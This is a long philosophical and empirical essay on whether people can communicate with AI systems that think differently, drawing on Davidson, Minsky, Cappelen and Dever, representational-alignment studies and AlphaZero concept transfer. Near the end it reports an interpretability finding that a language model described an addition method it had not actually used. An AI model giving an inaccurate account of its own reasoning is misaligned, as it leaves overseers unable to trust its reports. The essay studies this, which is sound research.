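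Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence of the senses, past, present and future, is simply a true theory. So if a language is defined as whatever fits that evidence, a different scheme is a set of sentences that are mostly true but that we can't translate. But we don't understand what makes a foreign sentence true apart from translating it. The logician Alfred Tarski held that a satisfactory account of truth for a language must yield, for each of its sentences, a statement like this: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half translates the German into English, so nobody could complete such a statement for a language that nobody could translate.

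A chain of translators doesn't help either. Suppose that we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but Plutonian can't be translated into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

Davidson then considers partial failure, where people can translate some of what a speaker says but not the rest. He argues that whether a speaker accepts a sentence depends on what the sentence means and on what the speaker believes, and an interpreter starts out knowing neither. In his example, a friend watches a ketch sail by and calls it a handsome yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands.) The friend may have misjudged the boat, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. If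 he has good eyesight and a clear view, a difference in usage is more likely.

The interpreter can only make that guess because he takes the friend to be right about nearly everything else: that there is a boat, that it is moving, that it has masts. With a complete stranger, he has to start by assuming that most of the stranger's sentences are true, judged by the interpreter's own beliefs. Davidson calls this charity and says that it "is forced on us". Without it, nothing the speaker says could count as a mistake. It follows that we could never have grounds to judge that somebody had concepts or beliefs radically different from ours. Davidson adds that we can't say everyone shares a single scheme either, because calling schemes the same makes sense only if calling them different does.

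The same problem of interpretation comes up with machines. If an image classifier labels wooden decoys "duck", it may have mistaken them for ducks, or its label may apply to anything duck-shaped. Its designers can collect more examples, but on Davidson's view the evidence will not always settle whether the classifier has a wrong belief or a different concept.

Davidson only partly supports the argument about useful AI. He agrees that communication needs a great deal of common ground, but for him that ground consists of shared beliefs, such as that snow is white. A machine could arrive at those beliefs by a process that no human brain uses, and it could have almost any goals. The argument also warns of a speaker we cannot understand, and Davidson's view rules this out, because anything we had good reason to call a speaker would already be largely intelligible to us. His argument applies only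 to speakers, so it doesn't cover AlphaFold, which biologists use even though it makes no assertions in his sense.

Davidson's conclusion may also be too strong. Even if we could never tell that a mind had concepts beyond ours, such a mind might still exist. In 1986 the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined people whose mental age never passes nine. Adults could translate their language, but these people could never grasp many of the concepts in general relativity. One of their philosophers might still argue, much as Davidson does, that it makes no sense to speak of concepts beyond their understanding. Some future machine might likewise have concepts that we can't grasp. A physicist and a nine-year-old can still talk about snow, so this would seriously limit our communication with the machine but wouldn't end it.

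### Ideas that any mind would need

Davidson argues that people must find common ground with anyone they understand, but he doesn't explain why minds with different origins should have any. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, offers an explanation in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He claims that people could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He calls his arguments "very weak", which is true of only some of them.

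The stronger argument is about arithmetic. Minsky once tried to examine every possible computer program, starting with the shortest, using Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a small table of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow looked at the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols one longer, which is a simple form of counting. Any process that resembled counting but differed from it would have been far more complicated. So a mind that develops by trying simple processes first should come across ordinary counting long before any alternative, wherever it evolves.

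Minsky calls this sparseness, and he shows how rigid arithmetic is by trying to remove the number 4. If 2 plus 2 makes 5 instead, then 5 is even, and 7 and 9 must be even too. After all the necessary changes, the numbers have the same properties as before, but some have new names. Making two different numbers equal causes another problem. If 139 equals 145, then 6 equals 0 and 4 plus 5 makes 3. A clock face works this way, with 12 in place of 6, but a shepherd using this system would count six sheep as zero.

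The sparseness argument relies on there being few short programs, which limits it to simple ideas. By one standard way of counting, there are (4(n + 1))²ⁿ Turing machines with n internal states and two symbols. That gives 64 machines with one state, 20,736 with two, about 17 million with three and about 26 billion with four. An idea that takes a long program to express has a huge number of similar alternatives, many of which might do nearly the same job, so two minds could easily settle on different ones. Minsky concedes that sparseness must fail at some point, "where complicated things can have all kinds of variations and alternatives". He also warns that people are bad at telling which of their ideas are simple. For example, standing on two feet seems easy only because the brain has complex machinery for it.

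Minsky's other argument applies beyond arithmetic. Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so it has to use them efficiently. A scene with 50 features, each of which may or may not matter, has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, about a quadrillion. A mind that treated every combination as a separate case would hardly ever see the same thing twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. To learn, a mind has to group features into things that persist, which is roughly the concept of an object. For similar reasons, Minsky thinks, it needs the concept of a cause, to predict what its actions will do, and of a goal, to decide how to use its time.

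Minsky's argument is a good reason to expect any capable mind to have objects of some kind, but not to expect it to have ours. A mind has to narrow down the quadrillion combinations somehow, and it could do so in many ways. A bat and a botanist both divide a forest into things, but probably into different things. So the argument supports shared forms of thought (object, cause, goal) much better than a shared vocabulary. It doesn't show that another mind would have concepts like "funny" or "harm", which are the sort Manuel needed Mike to have. Minsky also says the argument may hold only for minds still concerned with survival and control of the physical world, and that communication with aliens who have gone far beyond that "may be infeasible".

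People also tend to find it obvious that any intelligence must resemble theirs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warned in 2008 that most fictional aliens are humans in disguise. Even a creature made of crystal is a disguised human if it thinks like an English speaker of the late twentieth century. He explains that people predict each other by imagining what they would do in the other person's place. This works because human brains are so alike, but it fails without warning on a mind that is built differently. An alien with no sense of humour, for example, would not understand why anyone watches the Marx Brothers. According to Yudkowsky, people who respond by explaining why evolution must give any intelligent species a sense of humour are still assuming that other minds work like their own.

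His warning applies to parts of Minsky's essay. Minsky moves from counting to grammar and suggests that aliens may have something like nouns for objects and verbs for changes, because these reflect the best way to think. An imaginary critic in the essay objects that he might as well have the aliens speak English. Minsky can defend his claim about counting by searching through small programs, but he has no comparable search to support his claim about nouns.

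Yudkowsky's account also explains why people would fail to understand the lion. Using one's own brain as a model of another is very close to what Schroeder means by following someone. If Yudkowsky is right, people will often fail to follow a machine but think they have succeeded. They can still predict things without imagining being them, as meteorologists do with cold fronts. An AI trained on human writing may also be less foreign than an alien, though researchers would have to measure how closely its concepts match human ones.

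### Meanings that people lack

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever ask what makes a machine's output mean anything. In their example, a woman called Lucie applies for a mortgage, and the bank turns her down after a program called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550. Lucie wants to know why 550 is a judgement about her credit and not just a number. The bank shows her a network of ten layers with 128 artificial neurons in each, but no single neuron seems to mean anything. The bank's better answer is that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, adjusting it until its scores came close to theirs. With different data, the same network might have learned to guess people's political affiliation.

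Many philosophers hold that the meaning of a person's words depends partly on facts outside their head, such as the history of the words. Cappelen and Dever extend this view to machines by removing the parts that apply only to humans. If they are right, SmartCredit can express the human concept of credit risk even though its calculation is nothing like an assessor's reasoning. This counts directly against the second premise, which requires shared ways of reasoning as well as shared concepts.

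In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) later considered the harder possibility that a machine's outputs have meanings for which people have no words. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather, traffic and other data, and identifies what seems to be the crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an unknown disease, but it might also be a kind of cause that cuts across all human categories, so that people would struggle even to say what it was. The machine in this example has the concept of a cause, as Minsky would expect, but the particular cause is still foreign to people.

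In this case people at least know that the machine is sorting things into a category. With Cappelen and Dever's map-making AI, they might not even know what kind of thing the machine is producing. If it is allowed to redesign its own methods, it could start to mix spatial, temporal and political relations and use symbols that only make sense in combination, until nobody could recognise its output as a map.

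Davidson would object that people can always translate if they try hard enough. Cappelen and Dever give two replies. First, people might see that a creature is sorting things intelligently and still find that none of their own categories sort things the same way. This reply is stronger against Davidson than it may look, because the creature's behaviour gives people reason to think it has concepts before they have translated anything. Second, Davidson's method of interpretation relies on beliefs and desires, which an AI may not have.

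If translation fails, Cappelen and Dever suggest two other ways to proceed. One is to build a bridge by finding a human meaning that does a similar job. "Ouch" expresses pain rather than describing it, so "I am in pain" is not a translation. But someone who heard every "ouch" as "I am in pain" would get by very well. They call the result "communication*" because it resembles communication but isn't communication in the strict sense.

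The other option is to acquire the machine's concept. Inventing a word, "gloobish", for whatever feature makes the machine's red light flash gives people hardly anything they didn't have before. Someone who knows no Greek could define "iliadic" as whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means, but this wouldn't help them read Homer. To use the machine's concept as their own, people would have to stand in the right relation to it, and which relation is right depends on what gives the machine's outputs their meaning.

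A theory of meaning broad enough to cover alien meanings could end up covering everything. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a man who claims that his pet rock is telling him it is snowing, because the position of a rock's quartz crystals determines what it means. They respond by considering what meanings are for. An economist could recognise a recession among creatures who have no banks or jobs, because a recession is a slowdown of economic growth, and barter can slow down too. Similarly, a theory of meaning for machines has to show that the supposed meanings serve some of the purposes they serve for people, such as explaining actions or helping to pass on knowledge, which the crystals' positions do not.

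Cappelen and Dever conclude that AI systems could have alien meanings and that people could still find ways to communicate with them. They make a fairly good case that alien meanings are possible, but they don't identify an existing system that has them, and they call much of their work exploratory. Their optimism about communication is less well supported. The connections they describe in detail are between rival human theories of meaning, and for a sufficiently alien machine they offer questions to ask but no general method. They are also fairly hopeful about communicating with lions, but lions have a lot in common with us, and in some ways an AI has less.

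### What a listener has to grasp

One might reply that the second premise means full communication, not a qualified kind. The philosopher Constant Bonard defines full communication in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024), but grants that AI and humans trivially communicate in a broad sense. Biologists often count any exchange of information as communication if both the sending and the receiving were designed for it, so a chatbot that answers a question qualifies.

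Philosophers and linguists usually require more for communication, as Bonard illustrates with two stories adapted from the British philosopher Paul Grice. In the first, Ludo secretly leaves Merel's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect her. The detective does, but Ludo hasn't told him anything. In the second, the detective asks who the murderer could be, and Ludo looks him in the eye, takes out the handkerchief and throws it on the floor. Now Ludo has told him something, because he has shown his intention openly and the detective has recognised it. Bonard holds that genuine communication depends on both of these conditions.

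People rely on this constantly. Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party, and Pauline answers that he forgot his wallet. Nothing in her words is about beer. Adrien understands her because he assumes that she means to give a relevant answer. According to Bonard, a machine that communicates in this way needs several abilities, which he sets out as six questions for research:

- what it takes to mean something by a sign
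- what it takes to master principles such as relevance
- what it takes to keep track of what both parties take for granted
- what it takes to know the literal meaning of the words
- what it takes to work out what the speaker has left unsaid
- what it takes to have the concepts involved, perhaps including "belief" and "intention"

This is a more exact version of the second premise. It requires the machine to have certain concepts and certain ways of interpreting others, but not many other things that "human-like" might cover, such as having a brain or having learned language as a child does. Bonard discusses an argument that language models can't understand language because they start without knowing the difference between objects and processes, which people have to know before they can learn to speak. He replies that the models might learn this difference during training.

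Bonard proposes to settle the question with behavioural tests. Researchers would work out which mental abilities human communication requires, find experiments that detect those abilities, and run those experiments on the AI. Human-level results would be evidence that it can genuinely communicate. In one such experiment, Sally puts her candy in a box and leaves the room, and someone moves it to a basket. To predict where Sally will look, the AI has to attribute a false belief to her. In December 2023, by Bonard's count, most researchers denied that AI systems had a human-like ability of this kind, but the systems they had tested are now long out of date.

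Bonard's verdict is conditional, and he points out three ways in which passing the tests could be misleading. An AI may use a shortcut, like an image classifier that recognises cows only when they are standing on grass. It might also answer correctly without any intelligence, like the robot the philosopher Ned Block imagined, which looks up every reply in an enormous table of what a particular person would say. Bonard therefore wants the tests to probe the steps between input and output. This again requires the process to be somewhat human-like, though at a level that both brains and computers could satisfy. Finally, some communication may require feelings. A grieving man may want his friend to understand how the grief feels, which a friend who has never felt anything may be unable to do.

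### Enough to act on

Bonard's standard is sensible for friends and therapists, but it is much higher than people need for many other purposes. In the case of the unexplained deaths, suppose health officials have no idea what "gloobish" means beyond the flashing red light. The machine flags forty districts and recommends a change to the water supply. The officials make the change in twenty districts chosen at random and compare death rates over the next few years. If far fewer people die in those districts than in the other twenty, the officials have good grounds to make the change there too. They can check the machine's answer and act on it without sharing the concept that produced it.

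The officials still couldn't tell which districts to treat next if the machine broke down. Nor could they argue with it about a doubtful case or apply its discovery to a problem new to the machine. To do these things, they would need at least part of the concept, and a scientist would want all of it. For full mutual understanding, the machine would also have to grasp what the officials care about, and each side would have to be able to make sense of the other's aims, and perhaps to follow them in Schroeder's sense.

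People need to share more concepts with a machine to make requests of it than to use its answers. The officials can manage without the concept of gloobish, because they can see from the death rates whether the treatment works. It is much more dangerous for the machine to lack the concept of harm. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a rule, adapted from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, that no AI may injure a human being or, by inaction, allow one to come to harm. Nobody can give that order to a machine that has no concept of injury or harm. At best, people could look for one of the machine's own concepts that depends on how well people's lives go, and state the rule in terms of that. They could test the match by comparing the machine's judgements with people's on thousands of cases, but the two concepts might still differ on a case that nobody had thought to include.

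## Do people and machines arrive at the same concepts?

Even if people can't give a machine the concept of harm directly, they can check how closely one of its own concepts matches theirs. Researchers have done this many times, mostly with pictures and sentences. The results matter most for the third premise, that only a human-like mind has the concepts people have. A machine that sorted things into the same categories as people do, but was otherwise unlike them, would be a counterexample.

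### Measuring agreement about similarity

A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a system encodes a thing or an idea. In an artificial neural network, it is a list of numbers called a vector. Two networks' vectors can't be compared number by number, because one network may use 768 numbers and another 4,096, in no common order. So researchers measure how similarly each system represents every pair of items, then correlate the two lists of similarities. This correlation measures representational alignment, the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar or different.

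Take a lizard, a dog, a fern and a tomato, which make six pairs. Suppose that a person and two machines score each pair from 0 (nothing alike) to 10 (the same):

| Pair | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Lizard and fern | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Lizard and tomato | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog and fern | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dog and tomato | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fern and tomato | 5 | 4 | 3 |

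The person puts animals with animals and plants with plants, and so does machine A. Machine B sorts by colour and texture, so it puts the green lizard next to the green fern.

Each column averages 3. To correlate machine A with the person, we subtract 3 from every score, multiply the two differences for each pair, and add up the products, which gives 20 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 6 + 2 = 32. The squared differences add up to 42 for the person and 28 for machine A. Dividing 32 by the square root of 42 × 28 gives a correlation of 0.93. For machine B, the products add up to only 5, and the correlation is 0.13.

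A network's similarity scores can be calculated from its vectors. A common method is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results. If a network encodes a dog as (3, 1) and a lizard as (2, 5), their dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. A second network that stored the same numbers in reverse order, as (1, 3) and (5, 2), would also get 11. Two systems can therefore have the same similarity scores but different internal codes. Comparing scores tests for shared concepts in a rather limited sense, but it doesn't test for shared reasoning or motives.

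Another measure looks only at each item's nearest neighbour. The person and machine A agree on the nearest neighbour of all four objects. Machine B agrees with the person on two of them, since it also puts the dog closest to the lizard and the tomato closest to the fern, so it scores 0.5. That looks much better than 0.13, but picking neighbours at random would give 0.33 on average. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce.

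### The case for convergence

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that neural networks with different designs are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images or text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. A photo of a dog and its caption are like two shadows of the same dog. The more a network learns from either images or text, the more it has to capture about the world that produced both.

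"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training goal and training images. For each image, the researchers looked at its nearest neighbours, the images that a model represents as most similar to it. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks had similar neighbours, while weak models varied more. The researchers then compared vision models with language models trained only on text. Because these have no inputs in common, they gave the vision models Wikipedia images and the language models the captions, and checked whether the same items came out as neighbours. The match was low, with a maximum score of about 0.16 out of 1, but it was closer for language models that were better at predicting text, which is remarkable because these models had never processed a picture.

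Huh and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. In one 2022 experiment, a single linear conversion was enough to connect a vision model to a language model so that the pair could describe images. This would be surprising if the two networks represented the world in unrelated ways.

One of their explanations is that each new task rules out some ways of representing things. A program that only has to tell lizards from tomatoes can go by colour, but if it also has to tell lizards from ferns, colour is not enough. Few representations work for a network that can do thousands of tasks, and a larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best of them. Minsky's claim that simple searches keep finding the same arithmetic is a similar argument. The explanation should apply to brains too, since they have to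 make sense of the same world, and there is some evidence that it does. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, reported that the brain's high-level visual representations align with those of large language models.

### What critics say about convergence

It is not clear what the networks are supposed to be converging on. In the version Huh and colleagues spell out, the dot product of an ideal network's representations of two events would reflect how much more often the events occur together than chance predicts. Suppose dogs appear in 10 percent of scenes, leads in 5 percent, and both together in 4 percent. If dogs and leads were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.5 percent of scenes, so the pair is eight times as common as chance predicts. The ideal dot product is the logarithm of 8, which is 3 in base 2.

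*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations cannot converge on the pattern of events in the world, because that pattern is not itself a representation. It defends a narrower hypothesis about structure that different networks' representations share. The objection weakens the Platonic interpretation more than the measurements.

The similarity measurements have problems too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity holds only for the nearest-neighbour measure. Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws this conclusion from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) and warns that larger networks may offer more room for spurious correlations.

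Someone who compares every layer of one 12-layer network with every layer of another has 144 chances to find a good match. With 48 layers each, there are 2,304, so the best match would tend to improve with depth even if the networks had nothing in common. Researchers often report the best layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* used each network's best layer for its main comparisons with people. Many kinds of network matched people's judgements well, but the best layer was always the last one in some designs and in the middle in others.

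*The Concept of Representation in ML* also raises a more philosophical objection, that correlations can't show whether an internal pattern stands for one thing or for a mixture of things that usually go together. This is the same problem as with the wooden decoys. Two classifiers could agree on every photo in a test that has no decoys and still differ over whether "duck" covers a decoy.

### Translation without a dictionary

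In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell University trained a program to translate one model's embeddings into another's. An embedding is a vector that a network produces for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program received vectors from both models, but no pair of vectors for the same text.

Shape alone can be enough to match two maps. Suppose a map shows towns A, B and C, with A and B 3 km apart, B and C 4 km apart, and A and C 5 km apart. A second map, in an unknown script and unknown units, shows towns X, Y and Z, with Y and Z 6 units apart, X and Z 8 units apart, and X and Y 10 units apart. The distances on both maps are in the same proportions, so A must be Y, B must be Z and C must be X. If the three towns on each map had been equally far from one another, there would have been six equally good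 ways to match them.

Nobody could match the shapes by eye with thousands of texts in hundreds of dimensions, so Jha and colleagues trained their translator to satisfy several conditions at once. A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, a vector translated there and back should return to where it started, and texts that were similar before translation should still be similar afterwards. The resulting vectors were close to those the second model would have produced for the same texts, even when the two models differed in design, size and training data. The researchers treat this partly as a security problem, because someone who stole only the vectors could use the method to learn sensitive information about the original documents.

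Davidson's interpreter has to start from what a speaker says about ketches and yawls in plain view. Jha's translator had no such evidence, and it succeeded because the two models had arranged their texts in nearly the same shape. But both models had learned from human writing, and people write about dogs and leads together for human reasons. So the experiment shows that two models trained on human writing can be matched with each other, but not that translation would work between any two minds. A mind that had learned from something else might arrange its concepts in a different shape, or in one with too many symmetries to match.

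### The case for divergence

By contrast, Roundtable's *AI Capability isn't Humanness*, a post by the cognitive scientists Milena Rmus, Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal, argues that AI systems will become less human-like as they scale up. People think with little working memory, learn from the small part of their experience that they attend to, and often have to decide quickly. A language model learns from billions of texts, processes its whole context in parallel and can usually take several seconds to answer. More computing power loosens the model's limits but not people's. The post adds that training on people's ratings changes a model's answers but not how it produces them.

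The argument is sensible, but it covers only the reasoning process. Two systems could reason differently and still sort the world into the same categories, and the paper allows that outputs may become more similar with scale. It cites two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which newer and larger models did not necessarily agree more with people. That is evidence against steady convergence, but it doesn't show that models are coming to agree with people less. The authors' company also sells a service that tells humans from machines, so it has a commercial interest in the difference.

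*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar as an individual. She could become very good at this without becoming a drunk, and a model that learns to predict human writing need not become like the writers either. This is a good reason not to infer human motives from human-sounding text, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the model has human concepts, because the actress could hardly predict the drunks without understanding what they want and what is likely to offend them.

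### Where vision models differ from people

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence of a gap. It uses the odd-one-out task, in which a person looks at three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. For a network, the two images whose vectors have the highest dot product are the pair, and the third is the odd one out. Random guessing matches the human choice a third of the time.

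The researchers collected human choices at three levels. Some sets of pictures showed broadly different things, some showed things within a single category, and some tested where one category ends and another begins. They then measured how often several vision models agreed with the majority of people, both before and after a correction:

| Level | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
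|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the correction, the worst model did little better than guessing when the things were broadly different. One model placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, so machine B in the earlier example is plausible. The models did best at category boundaries, as expected of those trained to label pictures. Two general-purpose systems, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models or slightly outperformed them, but did clearly worse than the corrected models.

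To make the correction, the researchers started with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about 1,854 objects. They adjusted a large vision model's vectors until its choices resembled the people's, used it to label ten million new sets of three photos, and trained other models on the labels. Afterwards, the models' vectors for pictures of lizards were closer to those for other animals. When the objects were broadly different, the corrected models agreed with the majority more often than individual people agreed with one another, which is possible because a majority answer reduces the effect of individual differences. The models also became less certain in cases where people took longer to decide.

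The corrected models were better at other tasks too. When they learned new categories from one labelled picture of each, their accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a collection of photos that models often get wrong and people get right, it rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points. This is decent experimental support for the idea that sharing human concepts makes a machine more useful. But the result is partly due to the tests themselves, because people wrote the answer keys. Organising the world more as people do will naturally help a model sort pictures into pets and flowers, but it might not help in the same way if the model had to find an unknown cause of death.

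The correction also counts against the third premise. These models acquired more human-like categories without acquiring human brains, childhoods or motives; they remained the same kind of network, with different weights. Muttenthaler and colleagues don't think a perfect match is always desirable, since human judgement has flaws and contradictions, and a machine that makes different mistakes from people can help people catch their own.

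Muttenthaler and colleagues found that models with different training goals organised images quite differently before the correction, and much more similarly after it. This may not conflict with Huh's results, because the two teams measured different things. Huh's measure covers only near neighbours, while Muttenthaler's comparison covers the whole layout. Two models can agree on which items are closest together and still arrange the larger groups differently.

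*MAME*, a study that used people's feedback to explore which changes to an image they can see, found that people and models responded alike to high-level features but differed in low-level processing. They differed even though the visual cortex originally inspired the design of such networks.

### What ordinary language requires

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) claims that people and AI systems have to share concepts before they can share values. Its goal is for people to be able to talk to an AI in ordinary language as well as they talk to each other. This is a modern version of the second premise, and it is more careful than the original because it specifies the kind of communication.

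They argue that using the same words doesn't guarantee having the same concepts. They borrow an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a native speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and pointing at one of these means pointing at the others too. The same thing can happen with machines. One image classifier had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Its users had no way to notice as long as every wolf stood in snow and no dog did.

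Rane and colleagues also describe a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. By their account, the car had no concept of someone crossing there. A machine can therefore need a human concept to behave safely among people, even when nobody is talking to it.

Another of their examples partly undercuts their argument. A young child watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and insists that the tall glass has more. The child lacks the adult's concept of volume, so the two may find it hard to agree on a fair share. But the adult can pour the juice into two identical glasses, and then both can see that the levels match, which settles the question even though the child still has no concept of volume. Adults and small children regularly communicate this way, relying on tests they both accept.

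For ordinary conversation, though, the claim is plausible. Nobody can devise a test for every word in a sentence, so people rely on others to mean roughly what they mean by "pedestrian" or "careful". The meanings don't have to match exactly. Rane and colleagues note that two people can talk about apples even if one thinks of a sweet red apple and the other of a tart green one. They also warn that matching representations don't guarantee that a model uses its concepts as people do.

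### Learning from a program that taught itself

It is hard to tell which concepts a machine would form by itself when it learns from photographs and human writing. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a better test because it started with the rules and learned by playing against copies of itself, with no human games to imitate. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations that emerged during training. This is what we would expect if Minsky's argument is right, and it is better evidence than agreement between two learners that studied the same human material. But the evidence comes from a single game, which people invented and whose rules give every player the same pieces and goal.

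Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and then tried to teach them to some of the world's best chess players.

The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and assumed that it appears in the network as a direction, which a vector can describe. For a given chess position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a vector whose dot product with the network's activity was higher at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of the worse ones. For example, if the activity is (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) on a worse one, the vector (0, 1, 0) gives 5 for the first and 3 for the second. AlphaZero's layers had up to 16,384 numbers, so many vectors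 would fit, and the researchers favoured those with the fewest nonzero entries. They could also reverse the comparison to find what AlphaZero was avoiding.

To make advanced concepts more likely, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, of slightly different strength, disagreed about the best move. Most of the vectors were still useless or already familiar to human players, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

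The first filter kept only concepts that another machine could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 percent of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. To make sure it wasn't just benefiting from a stronger teacher, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved significantly less. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

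The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and recorded its patterns of activity. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could always reconstruct it better than those from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

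Four grandmasters took part, all of them current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each set. They first solved one set unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried a new set based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

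| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent correct (13 of 52) to 47 percent (24 of 51). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that they learned those particular concepts. All four players had the lesson, so we don't know how much they would have improved without it. They may have got used to the format, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned the puzzles at random. Schut and colleagues also mention priming, since a player who has seen a dozen surprising solutions might start looking for surprising moves in general. The researchers could have tested for this with a control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to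 unrelated puzzles, as they did with their machine students.

The average gain also looks less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports a gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts and fell for two, with a total gain of 11 puzzles, so the usual formula applied across concepts gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one would be needed to draw statistical conclusions.

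One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. Without the pawn move, that sacrifice would have lost the game. Strong players know every element of the plan, but the combination was unfamiliar, and the grandmaster called a similar idea from the same concept "not natural".

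So "concepts people lack" may be too strong a description. The novelty filter selects patterns that are more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but such patterns need not be foreign to human thought. The players could follow AlphaZero's plans once they saw them, and praised several.

The experiment still challenges the view that communication requires a shared way of reasoning. AlphaZero examines huge numbers of positions and has no words for its ideas. The researchers could not say exactly what the puzzles for a concept had in common, so they taught by example, much as Manuel offered to do with Mike's jokes. If the gains are real, a few solved puzzles were enough to pass on part of a concept that neither side could put into words. But the players had a lifetime of chess experience, and the researchers suspect that less expert players would need a different kind of teaching.

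## When an AI explains itself in plain language, is that how it thinks?

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can produce a fluent explanation when someone asks why it gave an answer. The explanation is often the one a person would have given, but that doesn't show whether the model reasons as a person does. Models learn to explain by training on explanations that people wrote, so they would sound like people however they got their answers.

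To learn how a model reached its answer, researchers have to compare its explanation with other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or how its answers change when the question changes.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding the ones (6 + 9 = 15), writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and adding the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, instead runs two calculations side by side. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

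This method doesn't involve carrying. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate is enough to identify the right one as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. Here it is off by 3.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is a correct way to add, but the model hadn't done it that way. The researchers traced the longer conversation too, and found the same two paths behind the 95.

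Tracing them took some work, because a single artificial neuron usually plays a part in many unrelated tasks. The method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail, has four steps:

1. Build a more readable stand-in for the model by training new components to imitate some of its parts. The stand-in for Haiku has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once, and many of them respond to something a person can name.
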